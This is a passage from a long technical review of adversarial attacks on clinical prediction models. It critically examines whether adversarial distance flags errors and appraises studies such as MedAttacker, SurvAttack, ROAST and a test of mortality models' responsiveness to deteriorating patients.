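| Confident predictions | 4 wrong of 80 (5%) | 36 wrong of 720 (5%) |
| All predictions | 68 wrong of 240 (28%) | 52 wrong of 760 (7%) |

Overall, predictions with a short distance are wrong four times as often. Among equally confident predictions, the difference disappears.

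The predicted label can mislead in the same way. In the brain-scan study, meningioma predictions were easier to flip and more often wrong (16 of 213, compared with 3 of 237 for glioma). In the 2018 study, predictions of death were harder to flip, yet about 59% of them were wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of predictions of survival. The attack results in that study leave out the false alarms, which may have been easier to flip. A comparison that ignores the label could therefore link short distances to more errors in the first study and fewer in the second.

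### Studies that use distance to find errors

The closest tests of this idea come from general machine-learning research. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) measures how much each image must be changed to flip its predicted label, then subtracts the amount expected for predictions with similar confidence. The paper calls this difference "adversarial distance", which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. If the difference is negative, the prediction is unusually easy to flip for its level of confidence.

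The hypothesis is that easily flipped predictions are wrong more often than their confidence scores imply. This can be tested by selecting those predictions, counting the errors against the true labels, and comparing that count with the number expected from the confidence scores. The attack used to flip predictions needs only the classifier's decisions, so a hospital could run the same procedure on a commercial model without access to its internals.

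*RAT* (2025) replaces the usual confidence score with a distance, each input's "robust radius", which it estimates with the fast gradient sign method. It treats a small radius as a sign of a possible error. The paper reports that the radius outperforms the probability of the predicted class on many benchmarks for detecting misclassified examples.

That is evidence that distance carries information about errors, but the result may not hold for a mortality classifier. With many classes, the distance depends on which other class is nearest, so distance and probability can rank predictions differently even in a linear model. A mortality classifier has only two classes, so any advantage of distance over probability must come from the network's curvature or from limits on the inputs. A hospital also needs to know how much information distance adds to the probability, not just which of the two is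 better alone.

### A test on held-out patients

The 2018 setup would be nearly sufficient for a direct test. Each of its five test sets held about 7,500 patients not used in training, and the network made roughly 1,100 wrong predictions on each set. The brain-scan study had 19 errors, far too few for such a test.

A researcher would attack every prediction, right or wrong, with the same settings and size limit. The attack must start from the predicted label and never use the patient's outcome. Many attacks on images use the true label instead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that these attacks need no change to an input the model already misclassifies. Every error would then have a distance of zero, and distance would appear to predict errors perfectly.

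The next step is to fit two models of whether a prediction is wrong, on half of the held-out patients:

- log-odds of error = f(z)
- log-odds of error = f(z) + b × log(distance)

Here z is again the death score minus the survival score, and f is a flexible curve. The sign of z gives the predicted label, so f accounts for both the probability and the label. If a short distance signals a likely error beyond what z already shows, b will be negative, and the second model will predict errors better than the first in the other half of the patients. The second model needs a separate indicator for attacks that reach the size limit without flipping the prediction, since their distances are unknown.

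To be useful to a hospital, the results should also show how many errors doctors would find if they had time to review, for example, 500 predictions, and chose them by f(z) alone or by f(z) and distance together. Both models should include record length, because an attack has more values to change in a longer record. Two measures that need less computation should also be tested, and either could replace the attack if it works as well. One is how steeply the score changes at the patient's record, and the other is how often simulated laboratory error flips the prediction.

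If b is zero, the distances would not show which patients the model has probably misclassified, but they could still help staff decide which entries to check before relying on a prediction.

### Instability over time and between models

An attack changes the record artificially, but instability can also be measured by tracking how a patient's predicted risk changes as real measurements arrive. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, CAREBench, in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*. It has six tasks, such as predicting sepsis and death in hospital. They froze each model, added or removed measurements at the end of a patient's record, and recalculated the risk.

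Their stability score averages the rate of change in risk over pairs of predictions made at most ten minutes apart, so a lower score means a steadier prediction. They also count flips, the times when the risk crosses 0.5. A rise from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a flip even though the change is small, while a much larger rise from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't count because the risk stays below 0.5.

Steady predictions were not necessarily accurate. For death in hospital, the large language model Qwen3-32B had the highest AUC, 0.861, and by far the worst stability score, 0.30. The steadiest model had a stability score of 0.0001 and the lowest AUC, 0.711. When predicting dangerously high potassium, that same model averaged 0.31 flips per patient and GPT-2 averaged 1.71, although their AUCs were close (0.784 and 0.812). Because these results compare whole models, they don't show whether a single model's unsteady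 predictions are more likely to be wrong.

Unlike an attack, which considers changes that may never happen, this measure uses changes that actually occurred. But Keoliya and colleagues point out that it does not account for real changes in the patient's condition. A predicted risk that doubles in ten minutes may be noise or a correct response to a patient going into shock. A model that always gave every patient the same risk would score perfectly. An adversarial distance avoids this problem because it describes a single record at a single time.

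Retraining tests whether a patient's predicted label depends on which other patients were in the training data. A researcher keeps the patient's record as it is, trains perhaps 20 networks on different samples of other patients, and counts how many predict death. If all 20 agree, the label does not depend on the sample, but if they split 12 to 8, it does, even if each network's own prediction is hard to flip. The five networks of the 2018 study can't provide this count, because each patient was in the test set of only one network and was used, or was eligible to be used, to train the other four.

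Comparing a patient's adversarial distance across the same 20 networks would also show how much it depends on the patient rather than the network. If all 20 networks predict survival, but the patient's distance is 0.05 in one and 0.25 in another, the distance depends mostly on the network.

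## Records made of diagnosis codes, where distance is a count of changed codes

Many clinical models take diagnosis codes as input instead of measurements. A record is then a sequence of visits, each with an unordered set of codes, often from ICD-9, a standard classification in which 401.9 means high blood pressure of unspecified type. When Sun and colleagues attacked laboratory results, they could penalise the L1 size of the change, because a sodium value can change by any amount. With codes, the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace one code, so the adversarial distance is the number of codes changed.

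### One replacement or two

In this invented example, a model predicts heart failure when its score z is above 0. The score is the sum of a fixed amount for each diagnosis, minus 1.4. The attack may only replace a diagnosis with a closely related one. For each of patient A's diagnoses, the table gives the permitted replacement that adds the least to z.

| Visit | Diagnosis | Adds to score | Best replacement | Adds to score |
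|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure, unspecified | 0.5 | High blood pressure, benign | 0.4 |
| 1 | Back pain | 0 | Neck pain | 0 |
| 2 | Type 2 diabetes | 0.6 | Type 1 diabetes | 0.3 |
| 3 | Shortness of breath | 0.9 | Wheezing | 0.2 |

The diagnoses add up to 2.0, so z = 0.6 and the model predicts heart failure. Replacing shortness of breath with wheezing lowers z to −0.1, so patient A's distance is 1.

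Patient B has the same record plus a code for swollen legs at visit 3, which adds 0.2 to z and has no permitted replacement. The same replacement lowers B's z from 0.8 to 0.1. The prediction flips only if the attack also changes the type of diabetes, which lowers z to −0.2, so B's distance is 2. If the attack could also remove codes, B's distance would be 1, because deleting shortness of breath lowers z by 0.9. Because the distance depends on which changes are permitted, a count is hard to interpret without a list of them.

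### Exact answers for small counts

The heart-failure records used in *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) average about 39 visits with 4.2 codes each, or about 164 codes per record. With ten permitted replacements for each code, there are about 1,640 ways to change a single code. A computer can try them all, and if none flips the prediction, the distance must be at least 2. The attacks on continuous measurements could not rule out smaller changes in this way.

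Trying every pair of replacements takes about 1.3 million runs, which may still be feasible for a small network, but trying every set of five takes about 93 trillion. Larger counts therefore usually come from incomplete searches, which give only upper bounds on the true distance.

Many attacks add one change at a time, each time choosing the one that moves the score most. This greedy search can miss codes that matter only together. If two replacements flip the prediction together but neither moves the score alone, the distance is 2, but the search may pick neither.

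Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, used the theory of weak submodularity to study when attacks on discrete data can succeed. The theory divides the sum of the gains from making each change alone by the gain from making them all together. This ratio is zero in the example of the two replacements. If the ratio always stays well above zero, a greedy search is guaranteed to achieve a certain fraction of the best possible gain. The guarantee applies to the change in the score, not to the number of codes needed to flip the prediction.

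### LAVA, which looks for a few influential codes

In *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack that aims to change as few codes as possible and to avoid noticeable changes. It chooses which codes to change by combining a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to each code, with the model's attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each part of the record.

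For models that use attention, the attack lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a model that ranks patients at random scores about the share of patients who have the outcome. Changing a few well-chosen codes can therefore greatly reduce a model's performance across a cohort, but this result doesn't show how many codes any one patient's prediction depends on.

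Watson and Al Moubayed later ran LAVA on MIMIC-III records, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. The accuracy of a mortality model fell from 81% to 43%, so the attack must have flipped at least 47% of the correct predictions. (They also describe the original result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%, but those figures are areas under the precision–recall curve.)

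### MedAttacker, which stops at a flip or at five changes

MedAttacker needs only the model's outputs. Ye and colleagues define the size of a change as the number of changed codes, and their attack works as follows:

1. Score each visit by how much the output changes when the model reads that visit after the earlier ones.
2. Score each code by how much the output changes when the attack removes it.
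3. Use these scores as starting probabilities to draw a visit, and then a code within it.
4. Try up to ten randomly selected codes from the same ICD-9 category, and keep the one that moves the output most towards the other label.
5. Repeat until the label flips or the number of changes reaches the limit. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning raises the probability of drawing positions that worked well.

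The main test allowed five changes within 20 visits. The table shows the share of all test patients whose predictions flipped, for three diseases and three models. HiTANet makes particular use of the time between visits, Retain is a recurrent network with attention, and SAnD is a transformer.

| Model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
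| Retain | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |

Random replacements flipped between 0.4% and 1.9%, so most single coding slips probably do no harm to these models' predictions.

The percentages understate how often the attack worked, because Ye and colleagues attacked only correct predictions but divided the number of flips by the size of the whole test set. For example, if HiTANet classified 80% of the heart-failure patients correctly, the reported 23% means the attack flipped 29% of its correct predictions.

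The search also missed some flips, because PWWS, an older attack designed for text, flipped more predictions in three of the nine cases. On Retain, LAVA did better for heart failure (12.3%) and kidney disease (10.9%), but worse for dementia (11.4%).

Ye and colleagues recommend building models from transformers because SAnD's rates were below 5% for two of the diseases. For kidney disease, however, SAnD's predictions were easier to flip than Retain's, so the evidence for this advice is mixed.

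### How much the permitted changes matter

Flips are far more common when changes aren't restricted to related codes. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) tests five attacks on an LSTM that predicts heart failure from records with 4 to 200 visits and 4,130 possible codes. With at most six changes, four of the attacks flipped 94% of the predictions. The fifth, a far slower search that tries every candidate, flipped 84%, probably because it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per patient.

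The limit of six changes is close to MedAttacker's five, but the success rate is several times as high. The two studies used different patients and models, so the permitted changes may not explain the whole gap. Running one attack on the same model with and without the restriction would show how much of the gap it explains.

### SurvAttack, where a change of rank replaces the flip

A survival model predicts the time until an event, so it has no label to flip. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked four models that use diagnosis and drug codes to predict the time until acute kidney injury. Hospitals could use such predictions to decide which patients need attention first, so the attack tries to change a patient's place in that order.

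The search succeeds when the altered record's predicted time passes a target time. If the target is another patient's predicted time, passing it reverses the order of the two patients. The search fails if the altered record first becomes too different from the original.

When a flip means a change in rank, one patient's distance depends on the predictions for other patients. Suppose the model predicts 3.0 years for patient A, 3.2 for B and 6.0 for C. A code that raises A's prediction by 0.3 years moves A past B, but passing C requires a rise of more than 3.0 years. If B leaves the hospital, A's rank becomes much harder to change, even though A's record and the model have not changed. Using a fixed cut-off, such as the predicted time below which doctors review a patient daily, would remove this dependence and make the flip a change of label again.

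The main results use the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5. The attack covered 3,549 patients.

| Model | No attack | Randomly chosen changes | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The average error in the predicted time roughly doubled for three of the models, and rose by 64% for N-MTLR.

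A c-index of 0.06 means that the models put nearly every pair of patients in the wrong order. The attack needs to know the outcomes to do this, because it has to lower the predictions of patients who stayed well for longer and raise those of patients who were injured sooner. Randomly chosen changes lowered the c-index to 0.33, but undirected noise should push it towards 0.5, so that version of the attack probably kept some of the same guidance, which makes it a less reliable comparison.

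The results also don't show how few codes it takes to change a patient's rank. For the 84% of patients with no recorded kidney injury, the attack sets a target time of zero. Predictions are unlikely to reach zero, so the search continues until it reaches the similarity limit or runs out of useful changes. The text describes a check for success, but the printed algorithm doesn't include it. Using the algorithm to measure distance would require adding that check and recording the number of changes made when it is first met.

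### Measuring similarity instead of counting

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that counting changed codes is too crude, because codes carry different amounts of information and a code's effect depends on when it appears. Replacing one sedative with another and adding a code for a heart attack both count as one change, but only the heart attack code makes the record describe a much sicker patient.

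They limit the attack with a similarity measure instead. A neural network, the encoder, turns each record into a vector E, using both the order of the visits and the tree of related codes. The similarity of the original and the altered record is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (E · E*) / (‖E‖ × ‖E*‖)

Identical records have a similarity of 1, and the attack must keep similarity at or above 0.90. The attack multiplies the amount each possible change moves the predicted time by e^(λ × similarity), and tries the changes with the highest results first. If λ is 10, a change that moves the prediction by 0.5 and leaves the similarity at 0.99 comes before one that moves it by 0.8 and lowers the similarity to 0.90.

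As another safeguard, the attack can only add or substitute a code that is closely related to one already in the record and appears in more than 75% of the records containing the existing code. This rules out swapping type 2 diabetes for type 1, since the two are closely related in ICD-9 but almost never occur together.

The study did not ask doctors to rate the altered records, so it is unknown whether the similarity score matches their judgement. The encoder learned its vectors by predicting survival, so it may give similar vectors to two different illnesses that carry the same risk of death. A successful attack may therefore show only that the encoder and the attacked model weight codes differently.

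The published examples give some reason to doubt that the encoder's similarity score reflects clinical similarity. For one patient, the attack lowered the predicted time from 6.03 to 4.32 by removing two codes, replacing four and adding five. These 11 changes are a lot for a record of 44 codes, but the similarity was still 0.96. Across all four models, the most commonly added diagnosis was a heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. This counted as a small change under the encoder's score, but few doctors would consider it one.

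The attack put 63% of the added codes in the last visit. This resembles the late hot spots in the 2018 study, but the reason may be that the last visit contains more codes. In the example patient, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes and received 7 of the 11 changes, fewer per code than the earlier visits.

### What a count can say about one patient

Many patients tie when distance is a count. MedAttacker flipped HiTANet's prediction for 426 of the 1,848 heart-failure patients. With a limit of five changes, those 426 can have only five different distances. The other 1,422 have no distance, either because the attack failed or because the original prediction was wrong. Raising the limit to 15 changes increased the success rate only from 23% to 31%, so most patients would still have no distance.

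Two patients with the same distance can have very different risks of a flipped prediction. Suppose each has 1,640 permitted single replacements and a distance of 1, but only one of those replacements flips the first patient's prediction, while 400 flip the second's. If a coder makes one of these replacements at random by mistake, the chance of a flip is 0.06% for the first patient and 24% for the second. Checking all single replacements already gives the share that flip the prediction, so a study should report it along with the distance.

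A patient may also get a shorter distance just for having a long history. When Ye and colleagues let the attack use up to 40 visits instead of 20, still with at most five changes, its success rate against HiTANet rose from 23% to 31%. Dividing by the number of codes doesn't solve the problem. If one change flips the prediction, that change is 20% of a record with five codes and 0.6% of a record with 164, but a single mistake is enough in both cases. Longer records also contain more mistakes. If 1% of codes are wrong, the short record has a 5% chance of containing an error, and the long one has an 81% chance.

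Whether a flip points to a weakness in the model depends on what the changed codes mean. The 2022 version of *MedAttacker* shows a patient whose predicted risk of heart failure fell from 0.70 to 0.33 after three replacements:

- Chronic airway obstruction became another form of chronic bronchitis. Two doctors might well code the same patient differently here, so a prediction that depended on this choice would depend partly on coding habits.
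- Lower back pain became a neck disorder. This could be a slip, but it should hardly affect the risk of heart failure.
- Alcohol abuse became alcohol dependence in remission. The next two visits still list alcohol abuse, so the altered history is odd, though a relapse could explain it.

The example does not show how much each replacement contributed, or whether all three were necessary. Finding out would take six more runs of the model, one for each single replacement and each pair.

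SurvAttack's rule about codes that occur together would exclude some of the most realistic errors. Recording type 1 diabetes for a patient with type 2 is a plausible mistake because the codes are neighbours and a patient should have only one of them. The rule is designed to keep altered records inconspicuous, so it is a poor model of coding errors. By contrast, if the attack adds a code for a heart attack, the record describes a different patient, and a good model should often change its prediction.

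Coding errors, like laboratory errors, may share a cause. Watson and Al Moubayed noted that some US institutions systematically inflate costs and that doctors bill for as much as they can. Claims data could therefore contain the same kind of exaggeration in many visits, and each exaggerated code would count as a separate change.

To measure exposure to coding errors directly, a researcher could have two professional coders independently code the same medical notes. The attack could then use only the code substitutions found where the coders disagreed, weighted by how often each occurred.

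## The 2026 ROAST study, grouping patients by the effect of a fixed attack

A researcher can run the same attack on every patient and compare the results, instead of searching for the smallest change that flips each prediction. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) do this to sort patients into a "less vulnerable" and a "more vulnerable" group. They then train an anomaly detector on data from the less vulnerable group only. The detector flags altered readings before they reach the prediction model. Their score resembles an adversarial distance, but a larger change in a patient's readings means the patient is more vulnerable, not less.

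### Three datasets, one altered measurement in each

The study attacks three prediction models, all LSTMs that read each series forwards and backwards. In each dataset, the attack may change only one measurement and must keep it within a permitted range.

| Data | Patients grouped | Model predicts | Altered measurement | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 12 | Blood glucose | Glucose sensor reading | 125–499 mg/dL fasting, 180–499 after a meal |
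| MIMIC | 13,000 | Death | Pacemaker rate | 150–200 per minute |
| PhysioNet | 40,336 | Sepsis | Heart rate | 120–140 per minute |

The glucose data come from people with type 1 diabetes. *The OhioT1DM Dataset for Blood Glucose Level Prediction* (Marling) describes eight weeks of glucose, insulin and other sensor data, with a glucose reading about every five minutes.

The glucose model predicts a number, the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, rather than a class, and the researchers compare that number with a threshold. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) set up this attack with thresholds of 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. A prediction of 150 mg/dL is therefore high before breakfast and normal two hours after it. The imagined attacker raises the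 sensor readings until the model predicts high glucose for a patient whose glucose is normal or low, so that an app recommends too much insulin.

### From altered readings to a profile

At each time t, the score is

R(t) = S × (altered value − original value)²

The weight S is the altered measurement's coefficient in a simple regression model, linear for glucose and logistic for death and sepsis. The scores in time order form the patient's risk profile, and their average summarizes the profile as a single number.

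Take three invented glucose patients with three readings each, and a weight of 0.5.

| | Changes in the readings (mg/dL) | Profile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10, 10, 40 | 50, 50, 800 | 300 |
| Patient B | 40, 10, 10 | 800, 50, 50 | 300 |
| Patient C | 10, 40, 40 | 50, 800, 800 | 550 |

Squaring the changes gives the largest one most of the influence on the score. Patient A's rise of 40 is two-thirds of the total change in A's readings but accounts for 89% of A's score.

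The weight is the same for every patient in a dataset, so it doesn't affect how patients compare with each other. It would matter only if the attack altered several measurements at once, which the formula allows by adding one such term for each measurement.

### Sorting the profiles into two groups

Elnawawy and colleagues cluster the whole profiles, not the averages. They compare profiles by dynamic time warping distance, which allows for shifts and stretches in time. The clustering starts with each patient in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the distance between their most dissimilar members. They then cut the resulting tree at the largest gap between levels, which leaves two groups.

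In the example, this groups A with C. Stretching A's final 800 over two steps and squeezing its two 50s into one reproduces C's profile exactly, so the distance between them is zero. A and B have the same average, but their first values must be matched with each other, and so must their last values. Each pair differs by 750, so the distance is about 1,061.

The researchers compare the median of the patients' averages in each group and call the group with the lower median "less vulnerable". The group of A and C has a median of 425, and B alone has 300. B is therefore "less vulnerable" and A "more vulnerable", although their averages are identical. The label describes a group of similar profiles, so an individual's score may fit the other group better.

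The real groups were very uneven.

| Data | Less vulnerable | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 3 | 9 |
| MIMIC | 889 | 12,111 |
| PhysioNet | 11,299 | 29,037 |

In a sensitivity test on the glucose patients, the groups stayed the same when the researchers changed the weight by up to 20% or the height of the cut by up to 10%. The weight result adds little because, with only one measurement altered, changing the weight multiplies every distance by the same factor, which has the same effect as moving the cut.

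### Why a larger change can mean the opposite

Suppose the model predicts 116 mg/dL, 9 below the threshold, for each of two fasting patients. Raising the sensor readings by 10 raises the prediction by 9 for patient D but by only 1.5 for patient E.

| | Patient D | Patient E |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the readings needed to reach the threshold | 10 | 60 |
| Squared change in the readings if the search stops there | 100 | 3,600 |
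| Squared change in the readings if they always rise by 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Squared change in the prediction after a rise of 20 | 324 | 9 |

D's prediction is much easier to flip than E's, as their adversarial distances of 10 and 60 show. If the search stops at the first flip, the squared change in the readings makes E look far more vulnerable than D, the same reversal as in the 2018 cohort scores. If the attack always adds 20, both patients get the same score, so the score doesn't show whose prediction is easier to flip.

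The last row separates them correctly. It is close to the measure the researchers used a year earlier in *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), which squared the change in the model's prediction rather than the change in its input. With a fixed attack, that is a reasonable measure of how strongly the model responds, although it ignores the starting prediction. A rise of 18 flips a prediction of 116 but not one of 100. The 2026 paper describes its score as a proxy for how strongly an attack can influence the model, but the formula contains only the attack's changes to the readings.

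### How much the attack's settings decide

The PhysioNet attack must place the heart rate between 120 and 140. A patient whose heart rate is 70 therefore needs a rise of 50 to 70, which gives a squared change of 2,500 to 4,900. For a patient at 110, the rise is 10 to 30 and the squared change is 100 to 900. Whenever the attack alters both patients' readings, the first patient scores higher regardless of the sepsis model's output, so the score mostly reflects how low each patient's heart rate was before the attack.

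For MIMIC, the lowest permitted pacemaker rate is 150, so a rate of 60 must rise by at least 90 and a rate of 80 by at least 70. Most patients in intensive care have no pacemaker. If the data store a missing rate as zero and the attack raises it, the squared change is at least 22,500, more than any patient with a rate of 60 or 80 could reach. The 12,111 "more vulnerable" patients might then just be those without a pacemaker reading. The group sizes are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Counting the pacemaker readings in each group would show whether it is correct.

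The glucose range allows changes of many sizes. After a meal, a reading of 100 must rise by at least 80 and can rise by up to 399, while a reading of 170 can rise by 10 to 329. But the minimum still matters. In the 2024 study, prediction errors were consistently larger with a minimum of 180 than with 125, both for the individual patients' models and for the shared one. Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher minimum.

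However, larger errors did not mean more flips. Across the six patients in that study, the attack turned 67.4% to 100% of normal predictions into high ones in the fasting setting, and 44.2% to 97.9% after a meal. After a meal, the readings have to change more, but the prediction also has to pass a higher threshold. A score based on the size of the change would be higher after a meal than in the fasting setting, even though the success rate is lower.

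One attack in *ROAST* is the fast gradient sign method, with a fixed step of 20 mg/dL for glucose. If nothing else limits the step, each altered reading has a squared change of 400, and the average depends only on how many readings the attack altered. The permitted range can also affect the size of the change. A reading of 100 raised by 20 reaches only 120, which is below both lower limits. If the attack then raises it to 180, the squared change is 6,400, which depends only on the original reading and the limit.

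The glucose groups provide a partial test of whether the lower limit alone determines the score. Two of the three "less vulnerable" patients had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings. Normal readings lie mostly below the permitted range, so the attack should have changed these patients' readings a lot. If only the limit mattered, these two patients would probably have been in the other group, unless most of the other patients' abnormal readings were low.

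That reasoning assumes a positive weight. An earlier version of the paper gives the weights as −10.78 for glucose, −0.76 for pacemaker rate and −4.52 for heart rate, and notes that their sign doesn't affect the clustering, which depends on the shape of the profiles. But the sign does affect the median rule, because with a negative weight larger changes give lower scores, and the group with the lower median would be the one whose readings changed most. Anyone reusing the method should take the absolute value of the weight and report the median change in each group in mg/dL or beats per minute.

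### The check on 12 glucose patients

The researchers compared the glucose groups with the share of each patient's normal readings that the attack made the model misclassify as high. The three "less vulnerable" patients tended to have the lowest shares, while the attack succeeded almost every time on two patients in the other group in both settings.

This is the best evidence that the groups reflect something about how the model treats these patients. A random choice of 3 patients out of 12 would have only a 1 in 220 chance of picking the three with the lowest misclassification rates. The check is also fairer than the one in the 2025 paper because the median rule doesn't use those rates, whereas Elnawawy and colleagues had used them to decide which group to call less vulnerable.

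But both the groups and the misclassification rates may follow from how close each patient's unaltered predictions usually are to the threshold. As with the mortality models, the researchers should compare the attack's result with a simpler ranking by that distance, which might pick out the same three patients. The published check also covers only the glucose data, so the labels for the other 53,336 patients are based on the score alone.

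### Whether the groups improve the detector

Elnawawy and colleagues expected that patients with irregular readings would teach a detector to accept almost anything as normal, so they trained detectors on only the less vulnerable patients, using both real and altered readings. They measured recall, the share of altered readings a detector flags. Compared with training on all patients' real readings, recall rose by an average of 16.2% against URET, a black-box attack, and by 3.93% against white-box attacks. These are relative gains, so a 16.2% rise takes a recall of 0.50 to 0.58.

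The main tests combine three detectors with three datasets, and one of the nine combinations accounts for much of the 16.2% average gain in recall. On MIMIC, the recall of the one-class support vector machine rose by 89.8%. If 16.2% is the plain average of all nine combinations, the other eight gained about 7% on average. The largest gain on the PhysioNet data was 3.13%.

The white-box average matches gains of 9.90% for a nearest-neighbour detector, 1.88% for the support vector machine and zero for MAD-GAN, a neural network. The gain of 1.88% was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The p-values fit a comparison across 12 patients, so these figures seem to come from the glucose data alone.

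Two changes could have produced the gains, since the new training sets contain fewer patients and also include altered readings. The study has controls for both:

- All patients, with altered readings added, to see whether the altered readings alone would help as much.
- A random set of patients as large as the less vulnerable group, also with altered readings, averaged over ten draws.
- The more vulnerable group, with altered readings.

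Training on the less vulnerable group gave higher recall than each of these, except where MAD-GAN's recall was already as high with the full data. Choosing those patients therefore helped more than a smaller training set or the altered readings alone. Precision, the share of flagged readings that were altered, fell in only one of the nine combinations, by 4.97%.

The random control compares the chosen group with the average random group. For the glucose data, running all 220 possible groups of three patients and reporting where the chosen one ranks would be more informative. If 30 of them did better, the clustering would be a mediocre way to pick three patients.

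Even a high rank would not show that the score measures vulnerability. The researchers' explanation is that regular readings make better training data, and regularity can be measured without an attack. They counted statistical outliers in each patient's unaltered data and found that the share varied widely. It averaged 11.94% of values among the glucose patients and reached 19.32% in the most irregular one. They add that this doesn't show that patients with more outliers are easier to attack. Training a detector on the patients with the fewest outliers would show whether the attack is needed to choose the training patients.

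Elnawawy and colleagues also report that recall improves more when the two groups are further apart. The distances were 37.84 for MIMIC, 32.46 for glucose and 26.10 for PhysioNet, and the largest gains in recall were 89.8%, 27.8% and 3.13% respectively. With only three datasets, the gains would fall in the same order as the distances one time in six by chance.

### Whether another attack would give the same groups

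The study uses four attacks: URET, the fast gradient sign method, a version of that method that takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its cross-attack test compares the detectors' recall but not how each attack groups the patients. A detector can do well against a new attack even if that attack would have grouped the patients quite differently, so the test doesn't show whether "less vulnerable" describes the patient or the attack.

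The 2025 paper comes closest to repeating this result. It found the same three glucose patients using the change in the prediction, but under the same attack. The two scores are also far from independent. Recent glucose strongly predicts glucose half an hour later, so a large change in the readings tends to produce a large change in the prediction.

Testing the agreement directly would be easy, because the researchers already have the attacks. They could cluster the patients once per attack, then divide the number of patients in both "less vulnerable" groups by the number in at least one. If each group has three patients and they share two, the result is 2/4, or 0.5. In a cohort of 12, two random groups of three share at least two patients about 13% of the time, so 0.5 would be weak evidence of agreement. The MIMIC and PhysioNet cohorts are large enough for a convincing test, provided that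 the permitted ranges alone do not determine the groups.

### Neither clinical severity nor instability

The researchers define vulnerability as susceptibility to the attack, not medical instability, so a patient whose condition is changing by the hour can be in the "less vulnerable" group. The label can also go out of date, because the method builds each profile once and patients recover or get worse. Elnawawy and colleagues recommend updating the profiles periodically.

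The score also doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong prediction would do. The 2025 version tried to include this by multiplying the squared change in the prediction by a severity factor. The factor was 64 when a patient with low glucose appeared to have high glucose, 32 when normal glucose appeared high, and as little as 2 when normal glucose appeared low. A prediction that moved from 65 to 185 mg/dL scored 921,600, and one that moved from 90 to 210 scored half as much, although both rose by 120. The first error is more dangerous because extra insulin could kill someone whose glucose is already low.

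The researchers had no clinicians to set these factors, so they chose them by hand. In 2026 they replaced the factors with the regression weight, which is the same at every glucose level. Raising a reading from 65 to 185 now scores the same as raising one from 90 to 210. They say weighting by clinical severity would need expert input.

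## The 2025 test-patient study, predictions that do not change when they should

An adversarial attack makes a small change to the input to flip a prediction that should stay the same. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its prediction when the input has changed enough to change the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this failure in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They could change what almost any image showed without changing the activity inside the network. The equivalent in a hospital is a model that keeps predicting survival while the patient gets much worse.

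Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested mortality models in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They took the records of patients who survived, altered them to describe someone in serious danger, and checked whether the predicted risk rose enough to trigger an alarm.

### The models and the alarm threshold

The models use data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The group trained them separately on 21,139 records from MIMIC-III and 30,681 from eICU, a database covering many hospitals. Each record has 17 measurements. In the MIMIC-III data, 13.2% of the records are from patients who died.

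Most of the results compare three models trained on MIMIC-III. The first is a small LSTM. The second, a channel-wise LSTM, has about 20 times as many parameters and processes each measurement separately before combining them. The third is a logistic regression on 714 summaries of the record, such as each measurement's average and minimum. The study also tested a transformer and several models built from decision trees.

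A model raises an alarm when it predicts a risk of at least 0.22. The group chose this threshold using data from separate patients, to balance missed deaths against false alarms. At the usual default of 0.5, the models would have raised fewer alarms.

### Turning survivors into test patients

The study has 177,507 test cases, but they all come from the records of eight survivors. Most were made by rule, from five of those records:

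- 7,075 cases change one measurement, such as breathing rate, and leave the rest alone.
- 42,500 change two, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure.
- 126,950 move six measurements into their dangerous ranges at once.
- 970 change the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, speech and movement responses.

The last 12 cases come from gradient ascent, described below, and start from the other three records.

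To change one measurement, the group goes through the measurement's whole range in steps of 1. For each value, they draw 48 random numbers around it, one per hour, and replace the patient's own readings with them. In the procedure printed in Pias's dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025), the spread of these numbers is the measurement's standard deviation in the data.

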